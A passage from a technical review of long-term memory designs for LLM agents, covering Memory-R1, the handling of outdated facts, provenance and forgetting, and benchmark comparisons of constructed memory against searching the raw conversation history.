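Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-R1*, trained one model to manage a memory and another to answer from it. The first, the memory manager, has Mem0's four operations. It receives a new piece of information x and the related old memories M, and chooses an operation o and the text m′ to store:

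(o, m′) ~ π(· | x, M)

Here π is the model's policy, the probabilities it gives to its possible outputs. The program applies the operation to the memory, and a fixed answering model then answers a question using the resulting memory. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to label the right operation.

In one LoCoMo case, Andrew adopts a dog named Buddy and later another named Scout. An untrained model treated the second adoption as a contradiction, deleted two memories about Buddy and added one about Scout. The trained manager chose UPDATE and wrote a single memory that names both dogs.

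In the better of the two training methods tested, the program samples a group of attempts and compares them. An attempt with reward r gets an advantage

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the Scout message, and only one, an UPDATE, leads to the right answer. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the UPDATE gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Training then shifts the model's probabilities toward the UPDATE. If all four attempts lead to the same answer, the model learns nothing from that example.

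The second model learned to pick the useful memories out of 60 search results and answer from them. With only 152 training questions, the pair was tested on 1,307 others from LoCoMo, where an LLM judge gave these scores:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mem0 | 45.7% | 53.3% |
| Same design, trained to imitate GPT-5 | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| Memory-R1 | 62.7% | 61.5% |

Memory-R1 clearly beats Mem0, but imitating a stronger model achieved most of the same gain, and nearly all of it with Qwen. The case for reinforcement learning in particular is therefore weak.

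The column headings in the breakdown by question type appear to be mixed up. The percentages under "open domain" fit a set of 727 questions, but LoCoMo has only 96 open-domain questions. Judging by the column sizes, the questions that combine facts are under "single hop". With Llama, Memory-R1 scored 59.8% on these questions and Mem0 scored 43.9%, but with Qwen the scores were 62.3% and 61.9%.

Much of the gain also comes from reading the memory better. Training the answering model raised the Llama score from 47.8% to 62.7%. That training added about 5 points when the 8-billion-parameter Llama managed the memory, and almost 16 when GPT-4o mini did. A company could probably get a better memory without any training by having a stronger model manage it.

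The reward depends on the training questions, so a model loses no reward by dropping information that no question covers. If the questions about contracts cover prices and dates but never exceptions, training may teach the manager to discard the weekend-repair exception. Exact matching also gives no reward for a correct answer in different words.

Long histories make it hard to work out which of many earlier actions led to a result. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) lists this problem, called credit assignment, among the challenges of learned memory. If the agent gets a renewal wrong in June, the mistake could lie in any write since January. Yan and colleagues avoid much of this problem by training on one new turn at a time, with each turn relevant to a known question.

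Two methods train models to read very long documents piece by piece. In *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model overwrites its memory with a new version after reading each segment. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfMem*, object that such passive updating tends to lose inconspicuous facts that connect two others. For example, "The Elm Street clinic belongs to Northgate" looks trivial until somebody asks about Northgate's repairs. InfMem's model checks whether its evidence is sufficient, searches the document for what is missing, and only then compresses the old and new evidence together. This works because the model has a question to check against, unlike an agent recording Dana's message in February.

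## What happens when a remembered fact stops being true?

A stored fact can be true when the agent writes it and false a few weeks later. Suppose the sterilizer company gives another customer, Harbor Dental, a 10% discount on 4 March and withdraws it on 20 May. In June, Harbor disputes its April invoice, and a salesperson asks the agent what the discount is now and what it was in April. The memory system can handle the withdrawal in four ways.

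| What happens to the March fact | "What is the discount now?" | "What was it in April?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It stays, and the program adds the withdrawal beside it | None or 10%, depending on which fact the model follows | 10%, if the search returns the March fact |
| The withdrawal overwrites it | None | No answer, or a wrong "none" |
| It stays, marked as replaced on 20 May | None | 10% |
| It stays, and the agent checks the billing system before using it | None | 10%, if the billing system keeps old prices |

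### Adding the new fact beside the old one

Appending the new fact takes the least work, and raw-history retrieval does it by default. But both facts match both questions, so the model has to choose between them. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested that choice in isolation in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*. They gave two small models four numbered statements per question and told them that when two statements conflict, the higher-numbered one replaces the lower. With the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers swapped one unrelated statement for the outdated fact, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 44.6% and Qwen3-14B's to 87.8%. In every new mistake, the model gave the outdated value.

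The test is probably harder than a sales history would be, because many of its newer facts are false in the real world, such as that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The models' training therefore favours the outdated answer, whereas no model learned Harbor's discount in training.

Showing the model dates helps here too. Murshed compared two memories that returned the same top-ranked statement for each question. One had overwritten the outdated versions, and the other still returned them further down the list. Without dates, Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly from the overwritten memory and 32.7% from the other. With a year beside each statement, it scored 98.3% on both. With a dated, append-only memory, a model can therefore answer the question about June as well as it can with an overwritten one, and it can still answer the question about April.

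Agents can also ignore a correct value after retrieving it. In the hard tasks of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved text contained the latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

### Overwriting the old fact

Overwriting removes the contradiction and shrinks the store, from 995 statements to about 467 in Murshed's test. But it also deletes the answer to the April question. If the company had overcharged Harbor in April, an agent with an overwritten memory would say the invoice was correct. *LEDGER* (2026) asked 93 questions about past values. Mem0, whose updates overwrite, answered 27 correctly, and in another 27 cases it gave a later value for the earlier date. A model that read the full history answered 74 correctly, and LEDGER's own memory answered 69.

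The program must also recognise when two sentences concern the same fact, and a mistake can permanently delete information. Murshed rebuilt a published method, ERASE, in which a model keeps, rewrites or deletes each of the five stored facts closest to a new one. When GLM-4.6 made these decisions, Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.0% of 150 questions correctly. When Qwen2.5-14B both made the decisions and answered the questions, 13.3% of the facts had no version left in the search results, because the model had deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement didn't mention. Murshed advises against overwriting facts when the history itself needs to be kept, as in audits.

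A product may not overwrite old facts when its users expect it to. Murshed found that version 2.0.11 of Mem0 no longer has the step that compares a new fact with the old ones and updates them.

### Marking the old fact as replaced

A program can instead keep the March fact, record that it ended on 20 May, and leave it out of ordinary searches. Zep's engine, Graphiti, stores such dates. In Murshed's test, it correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search did not use those marks. Qwen2.5-14B answered 59.3% of questions from the default results and 89.3% when valid facts were listed first.

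Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, propose a memory that retires facts as evidence against them builds up. Each fact has a key, such as "Harbor Dental, discount", and a value, such as "10%". The program counts the observations that support the value (s) and those that conflict with it (f), and estimates how likely it is to be still valid:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

It retires the value if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three outcomes. The second rule matters for long-standing facts because a value with ten confirmations and no conflicts has q = 11/12, and it would take 25 conflicts to bring q below 0.3.

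The main test, which involves no conversations, consists of 50 runs. In each run, a program works through 160 tasks in four phases of 40 and has to pick the right tool for each task. In the third phase, the tool that used to work stops working. The program isn't told about the change and sees only whether each attempt succeeded.

| Memory | Success after the reversal |
| --- | --- |
| Append only | 21.0% |
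| Overwrite with the latest successful value | 21.0% |
| No memory | 30.9% |
| Clear the memory after failures | 79.6% |
| TEPA | 95.0% |

Append-only memory did worse than no memory because it kept recommending the old tool. Overwriting did no better because it stored only successes, so the old tool's failures gave it no new value to write. The same could happen if the billing system rejected Harbor's discount without giving a reason. TEPA's 95% success rate means it failed about two of the 40 tasks, mostly before it had enough evidence to retire the old tool.

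These figures show that an outdated memory can be worse than none, but they don't measure how often that happens in practice. A fixed program chose the tools, whereas a language model would probably try another one after an error message. The test also supplied correct keys. When Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues corrupted 20% of them, TEPA's score fell to 77.7%.

One test used the language model DeepSeek-v4-Flash and questions from MemoryAgentBench in which later statements replace earlier ones. On short histories, TEPA scored 89.0% and append-only memory 58.3%, but plain overwriting also scored 89.0%. If the history states the new fact outright, retiring the old one has no advantage over deleting it for questions about the present. On the longest histories, TEPA scored 0% and append-only memory 35.0%.

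### Changes that nobody states

The company's message of 20 May might say only that Harbor moves to the standard price list on Monday. The move ends the discount, but the message doesn't mention the discount, so a program that looks for a direct contradiction may miss the change.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 cases in which a remembered fact stops being true. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave good answers 55.2% of the time when it read the whole history. It scored 92.0% on direct questions about whether the old fact still held when the change concerned the same attribute, such as a move to a new city. It scored 30.0% when the question was phrased as if the old fact were still true. A salesperson who writes "Please apply Harbor's usual discount" likewise assumes that the discount hasn't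 changed.

Five existing memory systems, all running on GPT-4o mini, scored between 5.1% and 17.8%. Chao and colleagues traced the low score of LightMem, the best of the five, to its write path. When new evidence arrived, LightMem found the outdated memory in 60.5% of cases, but its model marked only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update.

Their own prototype, CUPMEM, scored 68.0% with the same small model. For each new session, a model looks for old memories that the session might affect, including those on related subjects, because moving house also changes a commute. It marks each memory as still active or outdated. If the old value no longer holds and the new one is unclear, it marks the subject as unknown. This is useful for prices, because it is better for an agent to ask before quoting than to offer the wrong discount.

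### Checking the source again before use

An agent can also treat a memory as a hint and look up the fact when it needs it. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) recommends this and gives the example of Claude Code, which keeps notes about a project but can read the current files before it acts. For Harbor, the agent would query the billing system.

Each check takes time and a tool call, so *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) argues that the decision should depend on the action as well as the memory. In a simplified version, an agent should check when

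p · L > c

where p is the probability that the memory is out of date, L is the loss from acting on it if it is, and c is the cost of checking. If p is 5% and a wrong discount on a $40,000 contract would lose the company $4,000, the expected loss is $200, far more than a database query costs. For a rough summary of the account, the check may not be worthwhile. If the agent can't confirm a fact that matters, it should decline to act.

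An agent can check a remembered fact only if an up-to-date source exists outside the memory. Northgate's free weekend repairs may be recorded only in the conversation of 16 March, and rereading it would not reveal a later cancellation by phone.

### What a link to the source makes possible

Zep, TriMem and SoMem link each memory to the messages it came from, so an agent can recover a qualifier that the memory left out or show a customer the exact wording of a promise. Researchers call this record provenance.

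Links also help a program find everything that depends on a fact. If the agent concluded in March that Harbor would pay $36,000 this year, correcting the discount in May leaves that figure in the store. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measured how such outdated conclusions affect accuracy on 462 questions. After the original fact was corrected, accuracy was 90.7% while the old conclusion remained and 99.6% once it was gone.

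The same problem arises when a customer asks a company to delete their data. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) shows that information from a deleted record can survive in memories derived from it, and that a program can remove those memories too if the links between them and the record are complete. Real stores will rarely have complete links, because a model can drop them when it rewrites a memory.

A link to a source does not prove that a fact is still true. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a booking confirmation, which remains genuine and traceable after someone cancels the booking. The program also has to record that a newer document replaced the source, and the agent has to check that record. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), an agent inherits six memories but can make only a limited number of checks, so it can miss an outdated memory because it checked the others instead.

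### Errors that the agent repeats

Some memories are wrong from the start. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that store each finished task and use similar past tasks as examples. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following. If the stored output is wrong, the agent tends to copy the error, save the result and copy it again later.

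They compared four rules for adding records, with GPT-4o mini as the model in all three agents:

| Rule for adding | Health-record queries | Driving | Network attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add nothing to the 100–180 starting records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add only results checked against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

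Adding everything to memory was worse than adding nothing for two of the agents and made no real difference for the third. The strict rule stands in for a human reviewer. A company could approximate this rule by storing a quote only after a salesperson approves it.

Deletion also helped when the judge was reliable. One rule removes a record once the agent has used it several times with poor results on average. With strict checks, this raised the three scores to 42.7%, 51.8% and 67.7%. With a language model as the judge, the score on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because the judge sometimes removed useful examples. Deleting rarely retrieved records was safer. It cut every store by more than half and lowered no score by more than 1.5 points.

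A memory system can also check new information before saving it. MOSAIC, which Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, compares each new item with its nearest neighbours in a graph. If a model finds a conflict, the program updates the old item, rejects the new one or flags both for a person.

MOSAIC and six other systems were tested on guidelines for high blood pressure that contained 50 planted errors, such as a target of 160/100 instead of 130/80. MOSAIC caught 33, and none of the others caught more than seven. The gap is partly due to the models, because MOSAIC ran on Qwen3.5-plus and the others on GPT-4o. The score also doesn't count false alarms, so a system that flagged every sentence would get full marks. About 60% of MOSAIC's misses were contradictions between items too far apart in the graph, and the rest were wrong numbers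 that looked plausible.

Harbor's withdrawal is hard for a conflict check to handle because it contradicts the store but is correct. If the program ranks the March agreement as stronger evidence, it will reject the true update. For prices, it is safer to flag both for a person to review.

### Forgetting and consolidation

Many designs also let memories fade, as *Generative Agents* does with its recency score. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues, 2026) reduces an event's importance by about 0.1% an hour while the event waits for long-term storage, which halves its importance about every 29 days. Fading by age can't detect when a memory has become false. By 20 May, Harbor's discount would have only 16% of its original importance, although it was valid until that day. A recently stored price that changed yesterday would have lost almost none,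 although it is now wrong.

Forgetting is better suited to removing clutter than to handling outdated facts. The Microsoft team applied it, along with consolidation (here mostly removing duplicates), to 120,000 events from the issue tracker for the code editor VS Code. Retention precision, which reflects how many of the kept events later activity refers to, rose from 75.4% to 97.2%, and the store shrank by 58%. However, precision doesn't penalise the deletion of useful events, and nobody tested whether an agent worked better with the smaller store.

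Kerestecioglu and colleagues built a step that revises a memory when new information contradicts it. On LongMemEval-S, adding this step to the version of their system that removes duplicates changed accuracy little, from 76.8% to 75.8%. They say the benchmark has no real contradictions to resolve, but it does include questions about updated facts, and on those the step lowered accuracy from 83.3% to 80.8%. Plain retrieval scored 78.4%, within sampling error of the version that only removes duplicates. Merging similar messages into summaries lowered accuracy to 48.4%, because the summaries lost details needed to answer the questions.

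## Does constructed memory beat searching the raw history?

Constructed memory usually does not beat searching the raw history in comparisons that keep other conditions equal. In 2026 several teams compared constructed memories with a well-built search of the raw history. The search did better in most of these comparisons and took far less computation. Constructed memory did better on some harder tests, with very short prompts, and when the program could also search the original messages. Developers of new memories tend to report clear gains over simple retrieval, but much of the conflict between their results and these comparisons comes from how they set up the simple retrieval.

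Comparing whole products can't show whether constructed memory is better, because each product combines a way of writing memories, a way of searching them and an answering prompt, and any of these may explain its score. *On the Structural Memory of LLM Agents* (2024) was an early study to vary storage and search separately. The 2026 studies do the same with newer systems.

### Three ways of writing, three ways of searching

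*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) tested every combination of three stores and three search methods on LoCoMo's 1,540 usual questions. One store held raw chunks of three turns, one held facts extracted in the style of Mem0, and one held a summary paragraph for each session, roughly in the style of MemGPT. GPT-5 mini wrote the memories and answered each question from five retrieved units. In the combined search, GPT-5.2 chose those five from the ten best units by cosine similarity and the ten best by BM25.

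| Store | Cosine similarity | BM25 | Both, reranked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw chunks | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Session summaries | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% |
| Average | 73.4% | 57.1% | 77.2% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the search method matters far more than how memories are written. Averages for the search methods span 20 points, from 57.1% to 77.2%, while they put the effect of how memories are written at 3 to 8 points. Their table supports this less clearly, since the three stores differ by 7.8 points under both cosine similarity and the combined search, and by 13.3 under BM25. The 20-point range also depends on BM25, which few memory systems use alone. The other two search methods differ by 3 to 5 points, less than the gap between summaries and raw chunks. For a company that already searches by embedding, what it stores seems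 to matter at least as much as a better search, and raw chunks were the best thing to store.

The fixed number of units probably hurt the extracted facts, because five one-sentence facts hold much less text than five chunks of three turns.

The team also sorted the wrong answers by cause. With raw chunks and the combined search, the model lacked sufficient information for 11.4% of all questions, had something relevant but answered wrongly for 6.2%, and contradicted its own evidence for 1.2%. With extracted facts, it lacked sufficient information for 15.1%. This category includes both cases where the search missed the information and cases where the store never contained it, so the percentages don't separate the two causes.

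### Six memories and 64 search settings

Zhou and colleagues at the University of Queensland compared six constructed memories with retrieval from the raw history. The six include MemoryBank, which keeps pairs of messages along with a summary of each session, and HyperMem, which groups facts into episodes and topics. Qwen3-30B built every memory and answered every question. The researchers first ran each system with its developers' own search settings.

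| Method | LongMemEval-S | BEAM-100K | Minutes to build one LongMemEval-S memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw history, single turns | 78.0% | 56.0% | 0 |
| LightMem | 64.0% | 51.5% | 6 |
| HyperMem | 61.8% | 40.1% | 88 |
| Mem0 | 57.0% | 42.7% | 42 |
| MemoryBank | 56.2% | 53.9% | 8 |
| A-MEM | 47.4% | 33.5% | 215 |
| SimpleMem | 46.4% | 29.0% | 24 |

(The building time covers only calls to the language model.)

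Raw history's 14-point lead over LightMem overstates its advantage. LightMem searched with an older embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and with that model the raw turns scored 63.2%, slightly below LightMem. The answering prompts of A-MEM, SimpleMem and HyperMem also leave out the date of the question, which a model needs to work out how long ago something happened.

A second round of tests removed these differences. Zhou and colleagues left each memory store as it was built, used one answering prompt, and combined eight search methods with eight limits on the retrieved text (3, 5, 10 or 20 units, or 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 tokens). Raw history was still the strongest overall on both benchmarks, though its lead on LongMemEval-S was much smaller. With the newer embedding model and 1,000 tokens, the best raw-history method scored 73.2% on LongMemEval-S, compared with 69.0% for the best constructed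 memory. On BEAM, raw history scored 57.7% and constructed memory 54.4%.

Constructed memories did worse than raw history on the questions they should handle best. On LongMemEval-S, the best of them correctly answered 79.2% of questions about updated facts, compared with 88.9% for raw history, and 69.4% of questions that require combining information from several sessions, compared with 74.4%.

Constructed memory systems did better than raw-history search at declining to answer when the history has no answer. They scored 76.7% against 70.0% on LongMemEval-S, a difference of two questions, and 76.2% against 61.2% on BEAM's 40 questions of this kind. SimpleMem led on the first test and HyperMem on the second, although both were weak overall. Perhaps a sparser store returns fewer near matches that could mislead the model. When the researchers gave the model no retrieved text for such questions,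 it declined correctly every time. The advantage is still useful, for example to a company whose customers ask about discounts it never offered.

Constructed memories also did better against raw history when token limits were very tight. On LongMemEval-S they led at 200 tokens, about four short messages, and with the tiny model Qwen3-1.7B they led at every limit. On BEAM, raw history stayed ahead in almost every setting.

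On LongMemEval-S, LightMem used about 700 tokens per question, compared with 1,800 for raw turns, but building its memory took 114,000 tokens. It therefore uses fewer tokens overall only after roughly 100 questions on the same history, and its accuracy was 14 points lower.

### Information lost in writing and information the search missed

To separate the two causes of failure, Zhou and colleagues used oracle retrieval on BEAM, which labels the turns that support each answer. For each constructed memory, they gave the model every unit built from those turns.

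| Method | Accuracy with oracle retrieval |
| --- | --- |
| MemoryBank | 79.5% |
| A-MEM | 78.8% |
| Raw history, single turns | 77.7% |
| LightMem | 68.5% |
| SimpleMem | 62.1% |
| Mem0 | 59.1% |
| HyperMem | 55.0% |

MemoryBank and A-MEM support answers as well as the raw turns do. But when a real search had to find the units, their best results over the 64 settings were 21 to 22 points lower, and results for raw turns fell by about as much. Better search could improve these systems a lot.

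The other four memories scored 9 to 23 points below raw turns even with the search removed, so better search alone can't close their gap. On questions about updated facts, Mem0 scored 32.5% and raw turns 72.5%, although Mem0 has an explicit step for updating facts. But the tracing was coarse for some systems, identifying whole sessions for HyperMem and windows of 20 turns for SimpleMem, so their models also had to read material unrelated to the question.

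With oracle retrieval, MemoryBank and A-MEM scored about 82% on questions that combine several sessions, compared with 75.8% for raw turns. Written notes can evidently help a model combine scattered evidence, provided the search retrieves them.

Storing more information didn't guarantee better answers. An index of only the user's turns had a lower oracle score than an index of all turns (73.3%), but it did better with a real search, presumably because its contents were easier to find.

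### Gains and losses, question by question

An average score also doesn't show which questions a memory gets right. He, Zhoubian and colleagues compared 11 constructed memories with raw-history retrieval question by question. They use "memory benefit" for the questions that only the memory answers correctly, and "memory tax" for those that only raw retrieval answers correctly.

The raw-history search retrieves chunks that keep whole messages together, merges the results of BM25 and embeddings, and reranks them. In a two-round version, the answering model checks whether the chunks are enough and, if not, writes a follow-up query. Across three tests and three answering models, there are 99 comparisons between a constructed memory and raw history. The constructed memory beat the two-round search in 9 of them, never by more than 3.9 points, and the one-round search in 22. On LongMemEval-S with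 Qwen3.6-27B, the second round raised the score from 77.6% to 81.4%, and no constructed memory reached 81.4%.

Four of the researchers also worked on PlugMem, one of the 11 systems, so they had no obvious reason to make constructed memory look bad.

The losses of three systems against the one-round search are published figures, and the gains are calculated from the scores. All figures are percentages of the questions, with Qwen3.6-27B as the answering model.

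| System | Test | Lost | Gained | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleMem | LongMemEval-S | 12.0 | 8.0 | −4.0 |
| MemoryOS | LongMemEval-S | 11.4 | 7.2 | −4.2 |
| Mem-T | LongMemEval-S | 10.8 | 8.2 | −2.6 |
| SimpleMem | PersonaMem-v2 | 11.2 | 11.1 | −0.1 |
| MemoryOS | PersonaMem-v2 | 17.1 | 18.5 | +1.4 |
| Mem-T | PersonaMem-v2 | 15.2 | 10.5 | −4.7 |

On PersonaMem-v2, SimpleMem and raw retrieval have almost the same score but disagree on more than a fifth of the questions, so each may find information that the other misses. Retrieving from both a memory and the raw history, then reranking the combined results, raised SimpleMem from 73.6% to 82.8% on LongMemEval-S and MemoryOS from 48.2% to 53.0% on PersonaMem-v2. These combinations beat the two-round raw search by 1.4 and 4.3 points, respectively. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the extra source from that of any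 extra text in the prompt.

### How building a memory can fragment it

He, Zhoubian and colleagues found that building a memory can separate facts that were together, although many designs in the earlier sections aim to bring scattered facts together. Much as in the Queensland test, they gave the model the memory units built from the messages needed to answer each question. With these units, MAGMA and LightMem scored almost as well as the original messages did and far better than with their normal search, so the information was in the store but the search had trouble retrieving it.

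The researchers inspected such cases and described three patterns. The model may split one message into several units, and a necessary unit may rank far below the others. It may mix the evidence with other content, such as a long profile, so the unit matches the question less well. Or it may reword the evidence so that it no longer resembles the question.

In LightMem, a message that contained needed evidence corresponded to an average of 2.78 relevant memory units on LongMemEval-S and 5.78 on PersonaMem-v2. Some of these units probably repeat one another, but where they don't, the message's information is split and the search has to find several units to recover it.

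One LongMemEval-S question asks how long the user had owned new binoculars before seeing goldfinches return. The user had mentioned the birds while describing a walk "a week ago". SimpleMem stored the walk with the right date but stored the goldfinches as a separate fact, dated to the day of the conversation. The model answered three weeks instead of the correct two. With raw retrieval, the model received the whole message and answered correctly. The same kind of split could separate Dana Ruiz's 10% discount from the condition "only this year".

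Writing to memory can also lose information outright. Annotators traced 500 messages from the three tests to the memory units built from them. MemoryOS fully preserved 98.4% of the messages and PlugMem 79.6%. Memory-R2, a later trained system from the developers of Memory-R1, fully preserved 72.6%. When one user wrote that 500 points at a shop were worth a $5 discount, Memory-R2 kept the points but dropped the $5.

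Writing short facts also helped Memory-R2 on a question about how many properties a user had viewed before making an offer on a house. It returned each viewing as a separate fact, and the model counted four. Raw retrieval returned long chunks that contained too few of the viewings, and the model answered one.

### Where constructed memory came out ahead

MINT-Eval gives the strongest evidence for constructed memory in these experiments. Its histories include long dialogues, changing states, code changes from GitHub and revisions of wiki pages. With GPT-5.6 Luna answering, Mem-T scored 38.4% and PlugMem 37.8%, against 34.5% for the two-round raw search, but all three were below the 39.7% Luna scored when it read the full history. Luna did not build Mem-T's store, which came from a 4-billion-parameter model that Mem-T's developers had trained to manage memory.

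Constructed memory can help with material other than conversation. In one example, the task was to find which version of a software library a project's requirements file listed immediately after the developers had added another library. The answer was in a code change, a block of symbols and file names that doesn't resemble a natural question. Raw retrieval missed that change. MemOS and Memory-R2 had described each change in a short dated sentence, and both led to the right answer. Log files and exported tables might benefit from the same treatment.

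The gains on MINT-Eval are modest and vary with the model. With Luna, PlugMem and Mem-T scored above the two-round search, and the other nine systems scored below it. With Qwen3.6-27B, PlugMem's lead shrank to 0.1 points and Mem-T fell 2.7 points behind. The test's 1,557 questions came from only 60 histories. When Qwen3.5-4B answered, Mem-T led the two-round search by 0.9 points but used about 340 million tokens in total, compared with 19 million for the search.

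In a broader study from June 2026, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues tested 12 memory systems on 11 datasets and found that the best design depends on the task. Zep answered the most questions correctly on LongMemEval (48.0%), and MemOS had the most exact matches on LoCoMo. MemoChat, which keeps notes by topic, completed the largest share of a set of database tasks (55.4%).

Constructed memory beat raw retrieval on some of these tests. For questions about updated facts in LongMemEval, Zep's answer contained the reference answer 44.4% of the time, against 20.0% for raw retrieval. But these percentages are consistent with a set of only 45 questions, which would make the gap 20 answers against 9. The raw baseline also searched by embeddings alone, and the scoring required the exact words of the reference. Zep took an average of 155 seconds per question to build and search its graph, while LightMem took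 3.7 seconds to build and search its memory.

One experiment in the same study favours keeping the original text. The researchers had LightMem store the user's messages in different forms and scored its answers on LoCoMo by word overlap (F1). Messages stored as written scored 38.9, and summaries scored 15.6. In MemOS, a finer extraction setting scored 5.0 and a quicker, less selective one scored 40.8, although the finer setting did slightly better on LongMemEval. Two of the researchers work at MemTensor and helped develop MemOS.

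In *HEAMS* (November 2026), Goel, Lavoie and colleagues removed another source of differences by giving every memory system the same interface. The same agent can ask any system to retain, recall, delete or consolidate information. The study used GPT-5.6 Luna, and each search returned ten units.

| System | What a search returns | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | BEAM, 1 million tokens | STALE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
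| HippoRAG2 | Original sessions, found through a graph | 89.4% | 71.2% | 59.7% | 56.5% |
| MilaMem | Original turns | 81.6% | 73.2% | 57.3% | 56.2% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 81.2% | 71.0% | 44.9% | 48.3% |
| Letta | The memory agent's own notes and passages | 74.2% | 54.6% | 45.9% | 36.4% |

In HEAMS, the two systems that return the original text, HippoRAG2 and MilaMem, did best on all four tests. Their lead was very small on LoCoMo and LongMemEval but much larger on the longest histories. HEAMS didn't test plain retrieval from the raw history, so it can't show whether HippoRAG2's graph or MilaMem's checks for outdated turns added anything. It also ran each system only once and comes from the same team that built MilaMem.

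Besides accuracy, a company may want a memory that it can correct. Goel and colleagues asked each agent to forget 100 facts. MilaMem succeeded with 47, Letta with 19, and Mem0 and HippoRAG2 with none. No system carried out more than 3.7% of requests to change a fact when success also required updating related facts. Mem0's own deletion function wasn't available through the shared interface, so its zero is weak evidence about the product. Still, having a model write the memories didn't by itself make them easy to control.

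### Why developers report larger gains

Results for PlugMem show how much the baseline matters. PlugMem reports 75.1% on LongMemEval, compared with 63.6% for raw-history retrieval. He, Zhoubian and colleagues measured 75.8% for PlugMem and 77.6% for one round of raw retrieval. The two studies used different answering models, but PlugMem's score rose by only 0.7 points while the baseline's rose by 14. The first baseline retrieved ten turns using embeddings, and the second also used keywords and a reranker.

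The embedding model matters most when retrieval relies on it alone. Replacing the older MiniLM model added almost 15 points to the Queensland raw-history score on LongMemEval-S. The same change added only 3 points (74.6% to 77.6%) to the fuller pipeline of He, Zhoubian and colleagues, probably because BM25 and the reranker had already corrected many bad rankings. An embedding model more than ten times larger added another 0.6 points. LightMem's raw baseline used the weaker MiniLM model.

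How the program splits the history into chunks also affects the score. Fixed windows that split messages lowered it from 77.6% to 69.4%, but any method that kept most messages whole scored within a percentage point of the best result.

Developers also often give their baselines too little text, as Mem0 did with its limit of two chunks. But a fair limit can favour constructed memory if it is small, as the 200-token results show, and PlugMem gave its answering model only 363 tokens. A company with long histories, many questions per customer and a tight token budget could reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy in return for using fewer tokens.

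These controlled comparisons don't include the newer designs ContextFact, SoMem and MemSIF, so they don't refute the gains reported for those designs. However, MemSIF's lead of 14.6 points over raw retrieval on LoCoMo is probably overstated. Its baseline scored 71.2% with DeepSeek-v4-pro, while the hybrid search of He, Zhoubian and colleagues reached 75.3% on the same kinds of question with the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B. The evidence for SoMem is better, because Fu and colleagues had the same agent search the original messages with and without the topic documents, and the documents added 3 points.

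### What the controlled studies leave open

These experiments mostly used small or inexpensive models, and it isn't clear which approach that favours. A better model writes better memories. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o mini instead of Qwen3-30B to build Mem0's store, Mem0's score on BEAM rose from 42.7% to 54.2%, still below the best raw baseline's 56.2%. The other systems changed much less. But a better model also gets more out of raw text. On LongMemEval-S, the advantage of constructed memory shrank as the Qwen3 models answering the questions got larger.

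Researchers may also run other people's systems badly. The Queensland team replaced Mem0's usual embedding model with a smaller one, and the public code for SimpleMem lacks a feature described in its paper. He, Zhoubian and colleagues made several changes that helped the constructed memories, such as returning more units and turning on reranking in MemOS, but the memories still mostly lost.

Most of the tests use conversations between a simulated user and an assistant, and each LongMemEval-S history has only one question. A support desk might ask hundreds of questions about one customer, which would spread the work of building a memory over many answers. The scores from matching two rare words also suggest that many of the test questions suit simple retrieval.

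Outside conversation, the results vary by task. He, Zhoubian and colleagues gave agents running on Qwen3.5-4B a memory of earlier tasks. On 100 customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench, the agent solved 61 without memory and 69 when it could read the two most similar past tasks in full. With G-Memory, which stores general insights and condensed records of past work in a graph, it solved 78, but with three other constructed memories it solved between 51 and 62. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent did worse with every kind of memory tested than without memory.

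### Threader: raw messages, organised for search

If extraction loses information and search is the weak point, a designer can store the messages unchanged and improve how they are searched. Threader, a system from September 2026, does this. *Beyond Memory Construction* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) motivates it with a test of Mem0 on longer inputs, made by joining several LongMemEval sessions into one. As the sessions got longer, Mem0 wrote fewer and shorter memories, lost more of the needed evidence and answered fewer questions correctly.

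Threader stores the conversation unchanged and divides it into segments by topic. For each new turn, a small classifier based on BERT, a 2018 language model, reads the current segment and the turn, then decides whether the turn continues the segment or starts a new one. This process uses no large language model and never requires rereading the earlier history.

The program then makes three embeddings of each segment, one from the user's messages, one from the assistant's and one from both. Assistants write much longer messages than users, so in a single embedding a page of advice could outweigh a short remark such as "only this year".

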